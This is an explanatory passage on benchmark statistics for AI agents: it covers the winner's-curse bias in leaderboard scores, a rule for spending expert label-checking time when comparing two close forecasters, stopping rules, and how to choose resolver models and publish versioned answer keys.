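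Most published rank ranges account only for chance in which questions or tasks are in the test. This chance tends to make the top score on a leaderboard too high, because picking the highest score favours agents that were lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (November 2026) estimated the excess in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of tasks, ranking the models again and measuring how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full test.

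On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, which the method lowers to 78.3%. The 80% interval for each leader's rank runs from first to sixth, and the test can't reliably separate a top group of 13 entries. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated excess of 0.9 points in the leaders' scores.

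Neither the lower score nor the rank intervals account for wrong labels, and neither does the bootstrap on FutureSearch's leaderboards. On a benchmark with model-made answers, realistic rank intervals would be at least as wide as these.

### A checking budget for two close agents

To find out which of two close agents is better, an auditor should spend most of the time on questions where a wrong label would change the gap most. Under the Brier score, a flipped label changes the total gap by twice the difference between the two forecasts. Yue and Vance give a rule that applies here. For questions that take equally long to check, the probability of a check should be proportional to

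|p_A − p_B| × √(w(1 − w))

where p_A and p_B are the two forecasts and w is the estimated chance that the label is wrong.

Suppose agent A leads agent B by 0.010 Brier points on 1,000 questions, about 5% of all labels are wrong, and an expert has time to check 90 labels, about 20 hours of work at 13 minutes each.

| Difference between the forecasts | Questions | Chance of a check | Expected checks |
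|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 10 points | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| 2 points | 500 | 2% | 10 |

The expert finds two wrong labels in the top group, both of which favoured A, and two in the middle group whose effects cancel out. Each wrong label in the top group changed the total gap by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times. Correcting both therefore reduces A's lead by (2 × 0.8 × 2.5)/1,000 = 0.004, from 0.010 to 0.006.

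After the checking, the standard error is about 0.0037, so undiscovered wrong labels could still account for the rest of the lead. With a random sample, the expert would have needed about 225 checks, or 49 hours, to reach the same precision. If the expert instead chose 225 questions by the same rule as before, they would check all 100 in the top group, 100 in the middle group and 25 in the bottom group, which would halve the standard error to about 0.0018. A corrected lead of 0.006 would then be too large for the remaining label errors to explain, although it could still be due to the choice of questions.

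If several resolvers have answered each question, their disagreements can help estimate w. In the earlier example, 20% of disputed labels and 3% of undisputed ones were wrong. At those rates, the rule makes a disputed question about 2.3 times as likely to be checked as an undisputed one with the same difference between forecasts.

The auditor should also decide in advance when to stop. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, an auditor recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. All of the intervals contained the true value in only about 54% of trials. An auditor who stops as soon as the result looks decisive could therefore easily stop on a wrong result. Ameur and colleagues describe wider intervals that stay valid however often the auditor checks them.

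### Choosing a resolver and publishing its work

A benchmark can reduce shared mistakes by using a resolver from a company whose models it doesn't rank. That may mean using a weaker model, since a leaderboard usually includes the strongest ones, and a weak resolver can also misrank agents. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every agent correctly answers all the yes-or-no questions the resolver gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The resolver's answers then rank the agents in exactly the reverse order, because better agents disagree with more of its mistakes.

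If no outside resolver is good enough, the benchmark could have two strong models from different companies each resolve every question, then publish the ranking that each model's labels produce. A difference in order would show that the choice of resolver affects the ranking, though the labels could still be wrong if the order stayed the same.

FABench's records include a link, a quotation and the reasoning for each resolution. Publishing these lets outsiders find errors without repeating the whole search. An archived copy of the source also helps, since a page may change after the resolver reads it. Checking only one agent's failures introduces bias, so maintainers should also check questions that nobody has complained about. They should estimate the error rate from the random audit, without adding questions that were checked because of complaints.

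When a label changes, the maintainers need to rescore every agent against the new answer, not only the one whose developer complained. If they number each version of the answer key, readers can tell whether an agent rose because it improved or because a label changed, and other researchers who use the released answers can update their results. The maintainers should also keep the original key, so that an audit's estimated correction can be applied to the original scores. Adding it to scores that already use the audit's corrected labels would correct for the same errors twice.
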